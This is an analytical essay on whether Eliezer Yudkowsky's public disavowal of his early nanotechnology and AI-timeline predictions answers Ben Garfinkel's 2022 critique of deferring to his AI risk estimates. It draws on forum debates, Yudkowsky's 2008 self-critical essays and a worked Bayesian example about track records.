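# Does Yudkowsky's public renunciation of his early errors answer Garfinkel's critique of deferring to him?

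## Garfinkel's argument against giving Yudkowsky extra weight

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and a co-founder of the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and popularise the worry that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) could kill everyone. He remains a leading proponent of this view. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that the AI safety community has no central argument but does have a "central figure", Yudkowsky.

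On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post on the forum LessWrong that people soon called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would almost certainly lose its contest with misaligned AI. The post was serious, though some readers took it for an April Fool's joke, and it frightened people. In June Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement concerned with how to do the most good. Garfinkel thought that a fair number of people were now more scared than they needed to be, and that deference was part of the reason.

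Deferring to someone means moving one's belief towards theirs because they hold it, apart from any arguments they give. A patient who accepts a diagnosis without following the pathology defers to the doctor. Garfinkel saw the reaction to "Death with Dignity" as a sign of deference, because he thought the post contained few new arguments and would have drawn much less attention from another author. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the preceding months. Another asked how many people had read them. A MIRI employee who defended Yudkowsky at length in the same thread still agreed that deference to him shapes many people's views.

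### The conclusion and its premises

Garfinkel argues that, on AI risk, people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a large amount of time on the subject. He appears to have tightened this wording, since early commenters quoted "seems smart" and "a reasonable amount of time". He still recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he thinks AI may deserve more attention than any other threat to human survival. He also notes that Yudkowsky never asked for deference and has often warned against it.

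Garfinkel objects to the special weight people give to Yudkowsky's risk estimate, meaning the probability he assigns to misaligned AI causing human extinction. Garfinkel described that estimate as virtually 100%. His own estimate for existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century, a slightly broader category, was a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still called "extremely high". He argued that if the higher figure is wrong, people who adopt it will neglect other dangers, suffer needless anxiety and make their community look irrational or even threatening to outsiders.

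Two more terms are needed before the argument itself. A track record is the set of predictions a person has made, together with how they turned out and how well justified they were at the time. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results: someone who is right about 60% of the things they call 90% likely is badly calibrated, and overconfident. Garfinkel's argument then has four premises:

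1. (Relevance) A person's track record bears on how far others should defer to that person.
2. (Failures) Yudkowsky's record contains dramatic predictions that he made with confidence and that either failed or went well beyond his evidence.
3. (Lasting bias) These failures are signs of a standing tendency towards dramatic, overconfident views.
4. (No correction) Yudkowsky has not, at least in public, taken the failures into account.

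From these it is supposed to follow that his present near-certainty of doom deserves no special weight.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had long since disowned the early predictions and had written a series of essays about his youthful mistakes. This reply challenges Lasting bias, because someone who has found and repaired a fault in his thinking no longer has it. It also challenges No correction, which would be false if the defenders were right. It does not dispute Relevance or Failures.

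One commenter objected to using Yudkowsky's track record, calling it an epistemic transgression to attack someone's credibility when one could answer his arguments instead. Garfinkel agreed that analysing arguments is more useful overall, and said he had done a good deal of it elsewhere. But people do defer, especially newcomers, and someone with ten hours to spend on an unfamiliar field may do well to spend most of them working out whom to trust. That seems right to me, as long as track records supplement the arguments and don't replace them.

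### The nanotechnology prediction

Garfinkel calls only two of his examples "fairly clearcut". The older one is about molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom. In the essay Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky observed that laboratory instruments could already place single atoms. He recalled a graph in which the smallest objects people could manipulate reached the atomic scale in about 2035, and dismissed it as out of date. The engineer Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, by then put the date for nanotechnology at 2013. Yudkowsky wrote, "My own guess would be no later than 2010".

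Yudkowsky then argued that deliberate misuse was a "virtual certainty" and that the technology could destroy the planet. He also argued that civilisation would keep changing until it either built a superintelligence or wiped itself out, so the superintelligence had better come first. He remarked that this last argument works just as well over a thousand years or a million. The urgency therefore came entirely from the predicted date, which was based on a few laboratory results and a guess. No such technology had appeared by the end of 2010.

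Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced, in a mailing-list message of 18 November 1996 titled *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996), an essay called "Staring Into the Singularity", apparently the one that Garfinkel quotes. Garfinkel dates the essay's final updates to 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20. The MIRI employee in the thread accepted that Yudkowsky wrote most of the essay at 17 but assigned the 2010 guess to the later revision. The guess may be older than that, because the employee quoted what looks like the earlier text, in which Drexler's latest figure is from 1995 and the guess is already 2010. If so, Yudkowsky formed the prediction in his teens and let it stand when he revised the essay.

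Yudkowsky also acted on his fear of nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 1999 and 2000, set 2010 as the target for finishing a self-improving AI, and preferably 2005. He explained that this was the "probable deadline" for getting there before more destructive technologies, explicitly not a forecast of when AI would arrive, and he allowed that progress in both fields might be slower. Despite these caveats, he was proposing to found an institute to meet the deadline, which supports Garfinkel's understanding that the fear of nanotechnology was a large part of the reason for MIRI's existence.

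One commenter thought holding this against Yudkowsky was about as sensible as digging up anyone else's high-school essays. He listed some of his own bad opinions from that age, including that any given nuclear plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel, who had himself noted Yudkowsky's age, replied that teenagers who write silly essays don't usually go on to found an organisation and spend years of their careers on the idea. Another defender responded that it is worse to hold an alarming belief and do nothing about it. That is a fair point about Yudkowsky's character, but it doesn't make his forecast any more accurate. Garfinkel considers the case relevant because it resembles the present one. In both, Yudkowsky held an outlying view that a new technology would probably kill everyone soon.

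One commenter offered the stranger defence that nobody should count human survival as evidence against Yudkowsky, because nobody would be alive to count it if he had been right. A second commenter replied with an analogy. You are tied up next to a friend who is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. If you are both still alive twelve hours later, the friend was surely wrong, because the chance of surviving even ten minutes near such a bomb is about one in a thousand. The first commenter more or less conceded ("oops, I think").

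### The 2001 AI prediction

The other clear-cut example is about AI directly. In 2001, when Yudkowsky was 21, he expected a very small team at his institute to build a machine that surpassed human beings. He thought this "final stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010."

A defender pointed out that Yudkowsky called this "only a guess" in the same paragraph. The defender also said that the range reads more like a 70% interval than a 90% one. The MIRI employee agreed that the original was much more hedged than Garfinkel's summary, but still thought it was foreseeably overconfident. He found the timing less embarrassing than the belief that the institute's first, untested idea would work, which he called "very dumb".

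That distinction fits what Yudkowsky was writing at the time. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, a mailing-list message from January 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) explained that his expectations had changed because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network" (a cluster of ordinary linked computers). Another list member, Samantha Atkins, asked where he had written this up and where the development plan was. So the hedge covered the date, but there is no sign of one on his more extraordinary claim to know the method.

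Garfinkel also offers supporting evidence, some of it weak. The institute planned a new programming language, Flare, whose 2001 documentation promised to solve problems that no other language realistically could, though Garfinkel was unsure whether Yudkowsky wrote that passage. Yudkowsky also produced long designs for a thinking machine, and by 2005 he was saying that an improved version of his theory might let the project get by with fewer people, provided they were brilliant. Garfinkel admitted that he had not properly read the designs. He argues against them on the grounds that, as far as he knows, nobody has built anything significant on them since. That is weak evidence about their quality as theory but reasonable evidence that they were not a quick route to AI.

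The remaining four examples are more open to dispute. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to set off an abrupt takeover by AI. By the early 2010s, Garfinkel says, Yudkowsky treated arguments for AI risk as close to decisive even though they still had large gaps. In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to support claims about how advanced AI will behave. The sixth charge is that he never acknowledged this mixed record.

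### Cherry-picking

Garfinkel described the examples as cherry-picked and said that a full survey would "surely give a more positive impression". He defended selecting them this way by arguing that Yudkowsky is already enormously respected and often draws attention to his own successes, so readers have heard the other side.

A commenter objected with a thought experiment. Alice has a reputation as an extremely moral person. Someone hires an investigator to find every bad thing she has done, and publishes the list. Nobody thought Alice had never done anything wrong, so if the list is milder than her admirers would have guessed, they should think better of her than before. To learn anything from the list, they would need to know how hard the investigator looked, how much he could have expected to find, and how much good Alice has done.

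Garfinkel supplied part of this in reflections he posted after the discussion. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, not to collect errors, and came away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than its reputation. Later he wrote down the examples that came to mind first. He had meant them to represent the main belief behind Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, but realised he could not defend that claim and called them cherry-picked instead. He regretted not explaining this in the post. A commenter noted that he still spoke of "each stage", although both clear failures come from the same early stage.

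A list chosen in this way can correct the belief that Yudkowsky's record was nearly spotless, and Garfinkel had met readers who held it. The list gives much less support to his conclusion that Yudkowsky merits no more deference than other researchers, for which one would want to see the others' early predictions examined in the same way. Garfinkel made no such comparison, and he expressly declined to make any claim about his own record.

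### Originality against calibration

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison would favour Yudkowsky. He argued that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made any big claims, and that someone who does original work will get things wrong. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and only secondarily for choosing a probability. The effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over a decade, and Ngo thought this outweighed everything on Garfinkel's list.

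Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker but answered that this doesn't mean his credences merit unusual weight. He gave the example of a forecaster who in 2020 puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. Russia then invades Ukraine, and everyone else raises their estimate, though to something still much closer to zero than to 50%. The forecaster noticed a real danger before others did, but their shift toward his view doesn't show that 50% was ever a sound estimate. Garfinkel added that by 2022 the community had already agreed to take AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

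Rohin Shah, another researcher in the field, gave an example in which the estimated probability of AI killing everyone makes a large difference. If it is 99.99%, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps only in the remaining 0.01% of cases, so that work is worth 10,000 times less than it would be if AI posed no such risk. If the probability is below 50%, the work loses less than half its value.

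Ngo replied that people shouldn't adopt Yudkowsky's literal figures, but should correct them for overconfidence and then give weight to his outlook as a whole. Suppose a project's value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's claims, to which he gives 90% and Ngo 10%. If Yudkowsky's figure is halved for overconfidence and given 30% of the weight, with the rest going to Ngo's, the result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 0.2, only twice Ngo's own figure. Shah was unpersuaded, and observed that even under such a scheme, cutting one adviser's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 redirects a fifth of one's resources.

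Ngo is closer to Garfinkel on risk estimates than his tone suggests, because he too would lower Yudkowsky's figure before using it. They disagree about how much weight the corrected view should get. Here Ngo fairly objects that counting conspicuous failures will always favour people who say little, and Garfinkel never fully answers him.

### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel conceded something close to this. He had given two reasons for giving Yudkowsky extra weight: Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone and had devised many of the original arguments. He had judged that Yudkowsky's poor record at least offset these reasons. But he had hardly explored how to weigh them against each other, and he accepted that readers could fairly call the central thesis "importantly under-supported". He wrote that he should either have defended it properly or have presented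 the post as some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's estimates. He also said that he might drop the example about coherence arguments.

He did not withdraw the charge of bias. He still thought that the record suggests a substantial leaning towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, with the nanotechnology case as a striking precedent for the current one. Nor would he accept Yudkowsky's influence as a reason for deference. If Yudkowsky had published nothing, and a freak magnetic storm had planted the same ideas in his readers' heads, his beliefs would be exactly as reliable as they are now. (A commenter replied that the decision to publish is itself evidence, since it shows that Yudkowsky judged correctly what was important.)

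Garfinkel also stood by the public discussion of influential people's track records. He said it should establish what the person got right and wrong, whether the predictions were justified when made, and whether there is now reason to think the person won't repeat the same kinds of mistake. He knew of no public writing that gave such a reason in Yudkowsky's case.

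## What Yudkowsky disowned and which mistakes he explained

Yudkowsky's defenders could point to a short notice on his personal website and to his 2008 Coming of Age essays. In the notice, he disowns almost everything he wrote early on, without giving reasons. In the essays, he explains in detail how he went wrong as a young man, but he mostly discusses a different mistake from the ones on Garfinkel's list.

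### The notice on the website

Yudkowsky says on his website that, because he has been online since a young age, visitors should regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. He adds, "I do not share his opinions." The notice is undated, but the same page gives his employer as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which took that name in 2013, so he has edited the page at least once since then.

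A LessWrong reader copied out another, apparently older, version of the page. In it, Yudkowsky called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete", gave the same 2001 cutoff, and described 2002–2003 as "an iffy call". The current page doesn't mark any years as uncertain. People on both sides of the 2022 argument remembered the cutoff a little differently. Garfinkel credited Yudkowsky with disowning his work from before 2003, while Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was one of Yudkowsky's main defenders in the thread, said before 2002. The difference affects whether Yudkowsky has disowned a 2002 paper that Garfinkel also cites.

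Yudkowsky's notice covers both of the clear-cut failures Garfinkel cites, but it also covers everything else Yudkowsky wrote in those years, including views he kept. In one of the 2008 essays, he says that his early view of intelligence as "the lever that lifts worlds" hasn't changed. So readers can't take the notice quite literally, and it doesn't show which of the old opinions were false or what was wrong with the thinking behind them.

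### How he came to trust superintelligence

Yudkowsky (2008) explains his early mistakes in the Coming of Age essays, a series of twelve that he began posting in September of that year. He labels his younger selves by year and describes "Eliezer2001" as slow to give up opinions held by "Eliezer1997".

Yudkowsky's early errors began with his admiration for intelligence. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls questioning his parents' religion and being told that experience counts for more than logic. He concluded that people who play down intelligence don't understand it. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine clever enough to improve itself keeps getting cleverer, and he decided at once to spend his life bringing one about. When someone asked how he knew that such a machine would be moral, he took the question as another case of playing down intelligence.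 He reasoned that working out right and wrong takes intelligence, so a superintelligence would surely be supremely moral. By 2008 he saw this as a "happy death spiral", in which liking an idea leads a person to believe ever more good things about it, true or not.

He also refused to define intelligence. He explains in *My Best and Worst Mistake* that he was reacting to AI researchers who kept defining it as something easy, such as logical reasoning, then building that and declaring success. This was his "best" mistake because he expected no simple answer and so read widely in psychology and neuroscience. It was also among his worst, because vague terms allowed sloppy reasoning. He took the lesson that informal reasoning is a step toward knowing better, and that nobody should base firm conclusions on it.

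That advice would also have helped someone guessing the arrival date of nanotechnology from a few laboratory results, but Yudkowsky applies it only to theories of the mind. His account of his younger self is also somewhat generous. He says that when he had bright ideas he didn't "rush off to try and implement them", but in January 2001 he told a mailing list that he had worked out how to build an AI on a cluster of ordinary computers.

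### *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* is the most important text for both defenders and critics to examine. In it, Yudkowsky explains what was wrong with the argument that had persuaded him to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. He calls the underlying error "a mysterious view of morality".

The young man began by asking whether life has any meaning, and admitted that he didn't know. He then reasoned with expected utility, which scores an action by adding up the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability that life has meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so the score of any action is

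p × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term is the same whatever one does, so he dropped it and acted as though life certainly had meaning. Humans had argued for millennia about what the meaning was, which suggested to him that the question was too hard for them and that they needed a superintelligence to answer it. If the machine wiped out humanity, he reasoned, then either that was the right thing to do, or there was no right thing to do and nobody could object.

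The older Yudkowsky says he "couldn't even count the ways" in which this is flawed, but he names two. The cancelling trick works equally well if a meaningless world is worth 100, since (1 − p) × 100 is also the same for every action. He realized from this that he had been thinking of utility as something outcomes contain, when it is a way of ranking them. A worse flaw was his unstated assumption that any reasoning that compels a mind to act must be what humans mean by "right".

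The young Yudkowsky's two cases left out the possibility that a superintelligence could destroy everything of value in a world where value is real. A LessWrong reader illustrated this gap by imagining a superintelligence that tries to maximise value, then adding a gnome at the start of its decision procedure who changes "maximise" to "minimise". The altered machine is just as clever as the original but does the opposite.

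Yudkowsky draws several good lessons from his errors. One is that even a clever excuse for relaxing one's standards doesn't reduce the damage. Another is that he was skilled at refuting other people but had never applied that skill to his own ideas. This is motivated skepticism, which means asking "Am I allowed to believe?" about conclusions one likes and "Am I forced to believe?" about those one dislikes. He had also tried to reason around things that confused him, for instance by tying morality to consciousness and consciousness to undiscovered physics. Finally, he had relied on a "best guess", and he writes that his mistake was "thinking that saying 'best guess' excused anything".

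One of Yudkowsky's defenders later excused the 2001 AI prediction by saying that he had called it "only a guess", which is a little awkward for their side. Yudkowsky was writing about building a superintelligence on a guess, which is much more dangerous than publishing a guess. Still, his early forecasts and plans were hard to separate, because the predicted dates made the plans urgent.

The essay mentions nanotechnology once. Yudkowsky writes that of course his younger self didn't want to slow down, since humanity's survival was at stake if "the era of nanoweapons" came before superintelligence. He answers that nature doesn't care about such righteous reasons, meaning that even someone who really is in a race must not build a machine he doesn't understand. That may well be true, but the lesson then doesn't depend on whether the nanotechnology forecast was accurate, and Yudkowsky doesn't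 ask whether there had been a race.

### Nanotechnology and the ticking clock

Yudkowsky comes closer to the question in *Raised in Technophilia*. He had grown up believing that people who worried about new technology were usually wrong and often did harm. He first began to doubt this in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about whether it would be easy to defend against nanotechnology. Some people talked of unassailable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond won't stop a nuclear weapon, and that attack had been beating defence since 1945. While arguing this, he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at risk.

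He then decided that AI had to come quickly so as to arrive first, and he later found it damning that he had done this without going back over the beliefs he had formed while he thought technology was safe. He had been planning to rush AI anyway, and now he had a new reason. Garfinkel had understood the fear of nanotechnology to be a large part of the reason for founding MIRI, but Yudkowsky, its founder, admits that he had already settled on the plan and fitted the fear to it afterwards.

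But he doesn't count the fear itself as a mistake. In the essay, he starts to see clearly when he notices the danger of nanotechnology, and his failure is not following the thought through. He doesn't mention that he had expected the technology by 2010, or ask whether "virtual certainty" had been the right phrase for its misuse.

*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* discusses haste more fully and covers the year of the failed AI prediction. By 2001 Yudkowsky had begun to work on giving an AI good values, at first as a contingency plan in case his view of morality was wrong. The plan let him admit a 10% chance of error, then 20%, without facing the whole mistake at once. He thinks this gradual retreat did harm, because each small change of opinion gave him time to patch up the old strategy, and that he should have stopped and rethought everything that rested on the bad assumption.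 Instead he still wanted to charge in: "The clock is ticking, gotta move now!" The plan was for the institute to start coding as soon as it had the money.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky says he stopped in late 2002, when he saw that his early proposals, so far as they made sense at all, would have killed everyone, and that he "hadn't been updating" for six years. He needed to say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet". He says this is hard in a field where people gain standing by being ready to write code, and that he had absorbed the same attitude. This partly explains why he claimed so confidently in 2001 to know how to build the machine, but not why he expected it to surpass humans around 2008 or 2010.

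In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Yudkowsky describes how he adopted a new standard. An acquaintance bought him a book on the psychology of judgment. Then E. T. Jaynes's textbook persuaded him that probability theory, which he had been treating as a handy tool, is a set of laws. He resolved to accept only AI designs that he understood well enough to see why they had to be that way. His old theories fell far short, "so I threw them out the window." He does not go back in the essay to check the probabilities he had given his own forecasts.

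In these essays, Yudkowsky confesses to having been overconfident that things would turn out well. He had thought that the future was indestructible and that a superintelligence would be too clever to go wrong. His nanotechnology prediction erred in the other direction, since he expected a catastrophe that didn't come. Someone who learns that nature is "allowed to kill" him learns to take danger seriously, but this doesn't help him notice when he has overestimated a danger, and it could make him more prone to do so.

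Readers raised related questions at the time. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that making an AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on safety first was unlikely to win the race. Yudkowsky replied that a person cannot see what the problem demands until he stops paying attention to his rivals and "the ticking clock". He was again advising people on how to behave under a deadline, and he did not say whether his own earlier deadlines had been sound. Another reader asked how much his "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and found it interesting that someone so open about his failures still wrote like a person who had never admitted one.

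### The dispute over scope

Garfinkel knew these essays and expected people to cite them. His sixth example in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* is that Yudkowsky never seems to have taken his mixed record into account, at least publicly. Garfinkel acknowledged the blanket disavowal and the writing about early mistakes, but from memory and a quick re-reading, he thought that writing was about why Yudkowsky was so slow to worry about misaligned AI. Yudkowsky mainly faults his old plans for ignoring how hard it is to give a machine the right goals. Garfinkel added that, if anything, Yudkowsky tends to write as though he thinks very highly of his own technological forecasting.

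Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that Yudkowsky had published some 20,000 words of self-criticism, and asked which cognitive error was missing from it. Habryka made a similar complaint, saying that Yudkowsky had posted dozens of times that he no longer endorsed his views from before 2002, and had openly acknowledged that his predictions from those years were wrong.

Bensinger has a point. Garfinkel's summary gets the story the essays tell right but describes their content too narrowly. Vague concepts, one-sided skepticism, haste and a failure to update are general faults, and any of them could produce a bad forecast as easily as a bad theory of morality. Timing also favours Yudkowsky. In September 2008 his deadline for nanotechnology was still two years away, and the range he had given for superhuman AI ran to 2020. He could hardly have explained the failure of predictions that hadn't yet failed,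 although he could have said that they had never been well founded.

But Bensinger's question has an answer. The step from "this is physically possible" to "this will happen by 2010" is missing. The young Yudkowsky had some evidence of what was possible but little more than a guess about when it would happen. Someone could learn every lesson in the seven essays described above and still make this mistake, because none of them explains how to predict when something will be invented.

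Garfinkel could not find, for example, a post in which Yudkowsky said that he had spent years motivated by the belief that nanotechnology would soon cause extinction, that he had been wrong, and that he had applied what he learned to his forecasts about AI. He also could not find a similar post about the over-optimistic AI dates. He allowed that he might have missed something, given how much Yudkowsky has published.

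### What Yudkowsky later said about his 1999 dates

Habryka then produced a passage that does discuss dates. It comes from a long post by Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published about six months before Garfinkel's critique. The post is a series of invented conversations attacking people who predict when AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains or with evolution. In the opening scene the roboticist Hans Moravec projects human-level AI for about 2010, and an imaginary Yudkowsky objects that this sounds very hard to predict. (The real Yudkowsky was eight at the time.)

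Such a scene invites the reply that Yudkowsky once predicted dates himself. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, made that reply after reading a draft, and Yudkowsky included a paraphrase of their exchange in the post. In it, Muehlhauser mentions "a certain teenaged futurist" and suggests acknowledging him. Yudkowsky is reluctant because he dislikes people who fail at something and then argue that nobody else could do better, but he grants that readers might find it relevant. He then quotes his own words from 1999, which gave 2020 as the most realistic estimate for a self-improving AI and put "nanowar" before 2015.

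Yudkowsky openly admits that these dates were wrong. He speaks of "plain falsification" and describes his younger self as "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed". The admission covers nanotechnology as well as AI, and it shows that Garfinkel's search had missed something. But it is half a joke in the middle of a very long post about other people's forecasts, and Habryka himself called it "a somewhat obscure reference".

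Yudkowsky is less helpful on the cause of the error. A fictional critic he calls Humbali complains that the young Yudkowsky didn't even give a probability distribution, meaning a range of dates with a probability for each. Yudkowsky answers that almost nobody did so in 1999 and that it is unfair to hold a nineteen-year-old to later standards. He jokes that he hadn't yet told the forerunners of effective altruism to do it. A commenter under Garfinkel's post replied that the economist Robin Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996, and Habryka accepted that these were good points. They weaken the excuse but don't refute it, because betting markets aren't quite the same thing as probability distributions. Yudkowsky's own 2001 prediction weakens it further, since he gave a fifteen-year range and said which part was most likely, and the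 method still looked overconfident even to a defender.

Yudkowsky undercuts the excuse himself a few lines later. He says wide distributions "centered on the same medians" would only have hidden the failure, because the same "basically bad thought processes" would have produced them. So the real fault lay in how he arrived at the dates, which he doesn't describe. He says the subject was too much of a digression and that he might post something separately. Habryka took the passage as a straightforward confession that Yudkowsky hadn't known about cognitive biases or thought enough about thinking well, and wouldn't make the same mistakes today. That is a fair summary of what Yudkowsky admits, but the claim that he wouldn't repeat the mistakes is mostly Habryka's own.

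Humbali also worries that the young man must have a deep character defect that people almost never outgrow, which is close to Garfinkel's claim of a lasting bias. Yudkowsky treats this worry as a joke, but he also answers seriously that the young man kept a promising future because he was willing to be wrong without protecting his dignity.

### How much of Garfinkel's list this covers

Two documents from after 2001 make it less clear what Yudkowsky disowned. "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a 2002 paper, set out his theory of how to build a mind. The current website notice doesn't cover it, but he seems to include it among the theories he threw out, though he doesn't name it. A commenter who had followed his work since about 2003 thought it a mistake to call the paper wrong merely because modern AI works differently. In a 2005 recruiting text, Yudkowsky told prospective programmers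 that the institute would use the paper's "successor" and that "The theory of AI is a lot easier than the practice". He had called his full stop by then, yet he was still recruiting people to build the machine.

Yudkowsky has not renounced the views in the remaining three examples, because he still holds them. Habryka is right that a critic can argue either that these views are wrong or that Yudkowsky has abandoned them without admitting it, but not both. This narrows Garfinkel's sixth charge to the early predictions. It also means that Yudkowsky's defenders can't use the renunciation to answer the three later examples and have to defend the views themselves, as Habryka did.

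| Garfinkel's example | Disowned? | Admitted to be false? | Cause explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nanotechnology by 2010 and probable extinction | Yes, by the website notice | Yes in substance: in 2021 he admitted that his 1999 date for "nanowar" was wrong | Only in general terms |
| 2. Superhuman AI by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Yes, by the website notice | Indirectly: the 2021 admission concerns his 1999 estimate | Partly: he explained his haste and his faith in the plan, but not the dates |
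| 2, supporting evidence: "Levels of Organization" (2002) | Not by the current notice; apparently yes in the essays | Apparently, as a route to AI | Yes: he had relied on ideas that merely seemed good |
| 2, supporting evidence: recruiting text (2005) | Not by the notice or the essays | Not there either | No |
| 3. Abrupt takeover by a small team's AI | No, he still holds the view | No | Does not arise |
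| 4. Early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive | No, he still holds the view | No | Does not arise |
| 5. Coherence arguments as forceful | No, he still holds the view | No | Does not arise |

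## What admitting an error is evidence of

Yudkowsky has disowned both of the clear-cut failures on Garfinkel's list and has admitted that his 1999 dates were wrong. People who mention this in his defence could mean that the errors no longer belong in his track record or, more modestly, that they belong there but should count for less. They could also mean that admitting the errors shows such good judgment that he now deserves more trust than if he had never made the predictions.

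### Disowning a prediction does not erase it

In the comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Oliver Habryka complained that about half of Garfinkel's examples came from a period whose opinions Yudkowsky had explicitly disavowed. Habryka said he would feel "deeply frustrated and confused" if a critic found one of his school essays, marked at the top as a dumb opinion he didn't endorse, and used it to argue that he was wrong about important questions today.

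That reaction would be fair if the critic thought Habryka still held the opinion. But another commenter pointed out that Garfinkel was using the old views as a sample of Yudkowsky's forecasting, not claiming that Yudkowsky still held them, and that disowning an opinion "doesn't erase a bad prediction from your track record".

If disavowing an error removed it from a person's track record, track records would be useless. As one commenter wrote, "If EY gets to disavow his mistakes, so does everyone else." Suppose a forecaster calls ten events 90% likely, six of them happen, and he disowns the other four forecasts. Excluding those four would give him a perfect score, even though anyone who relied on him was let down four times in ten.

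### How much a disavowal is worth

Habryka replied that the disavowal still matters, even if it doesn't erase the errors, because people would clearly trust Yudkowsky less if he said he had merely been unlucky, still stood by his old reasoning, and would predict the same again on the same evidence. A forecaster who visibly learns from a mistake should therefore gain some trust that he won't repeat it. Garfinkel didn't dispute this principle, but said that one of his main questions was whether Yudkowsky had visibly learned.

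Another commenter thought that the twenty years since the failed predictions were a good reason not to take them too seriously, but that Yudkowsky's disavowing them "after seeing they were false" was a bad reason.

Both can be right, because they are comparing Yudkowsky with different people. Habryka compares him with a stubborn forecaster who keeps defending his failed predictions. The other commenter seems to compare him with ordinary forecasters, nearly all of whom will drop a prediction once its date has passed.

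An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Call a forecaster "prone" if he is still inclined to make overconfident predictions of catastrophe, and suppose the probability that he is prone is 0.30 before we look at his record. The odds are then 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, we multiply these odds by how likely the new evidence is if he is prone, divided by how likely it is if he isn't. If a failed prediction of catastrophe is four times as likely if he is prone as if he isn't, the odds rise to about 1.71, a probability of 0.63.

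The table shows what happens next under different responses to the failure. Each row starts again from 0.63.

| His response to the failure | Share of prone forecasters who respond this way | Share of other forecasters | Ratio | Probability that he is still prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disavows the prediction | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Refuses to disavow it | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.87 |
| Gives a specific diagnosis and changes his behaviour | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.36 |

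On these numbers, Habryka is right that a refusal would be damning. But a disavowal is still weak evidence, because someone who hasn't changed can easily give one too. Here it moves the probability only from 0.63 to 0.59. A specific diagnosis followed by different behaviour is much stronger evidence, because it is harder to produce without having learned something.

However, 0.36 is still above 0.30. The failure multiplied the odds by four, so only a response with a ratio below one quarter can make Yudkowsky look better than he did before anyone examined his record. If 12% of prone forecasters would diagnose the error and change their behaviour, against 60% of the others, the ratio would be one fifth and the probability would fall to 0.26. Admitting an error can therefore be good evidence of judgment on balance, but only if people who haven't learned very rarely do the same.

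An error is easier to admit once events have exposed it. Yudkowsky threw out his early AI designs around the end of 2002, when the most likely dates in his 2001 prediction were still years away, so it is unfair to call that change hindsight. But he published his explicit admission about the dates in 2021, after 2010, 2015 and 2020 had all passed, and by then almost anyone would have admitted the error.

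What a person admits can also count against them. In a separate dispute, a LessWrong commenter distinguished being simply wrong from being wrong in a way that should have been obvious, which points to faulty methods and not just bad luck. Yudkowsky blamed his early dates on "basically bad thought processes". That is more candid than pleading bad luck, but it also confirms that Garfinkel was right to read the failure as a sign of how Yudkowsky thought at the time. The admission helps Yudkowsky's case today only if he has replaced those processes with better ones.

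### What the nanotechnology failure counts against

Bensinger called Yudkowsky's mistaken date for nanotechnology "obviously Bayesian evidence" that Yudkowsky may expect new technologies too early in general, though he doubted that this was still true of Yudkowsky's later views on AI. He noted that Eric Drexler, the main authority on nanotechnology, had been wrong by roughly as much, and that Yudkowsky may partly have been deferring to him. Bensinger thought such deference would make the case a little less relevant but wouldn't excuse the wrong answer.

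He also disputed the charge of alarmism. He thought the young Yudkowsky was right that widespread access to nanotechnology would be extremely dangerous, since some people would want to destroy the world if they could. He suggested that by the "virtual certainty" of misuse, Yudkowsky might have meant only that somebody would misuse the technology, not necessarily on a scale that would wipe out humanity.

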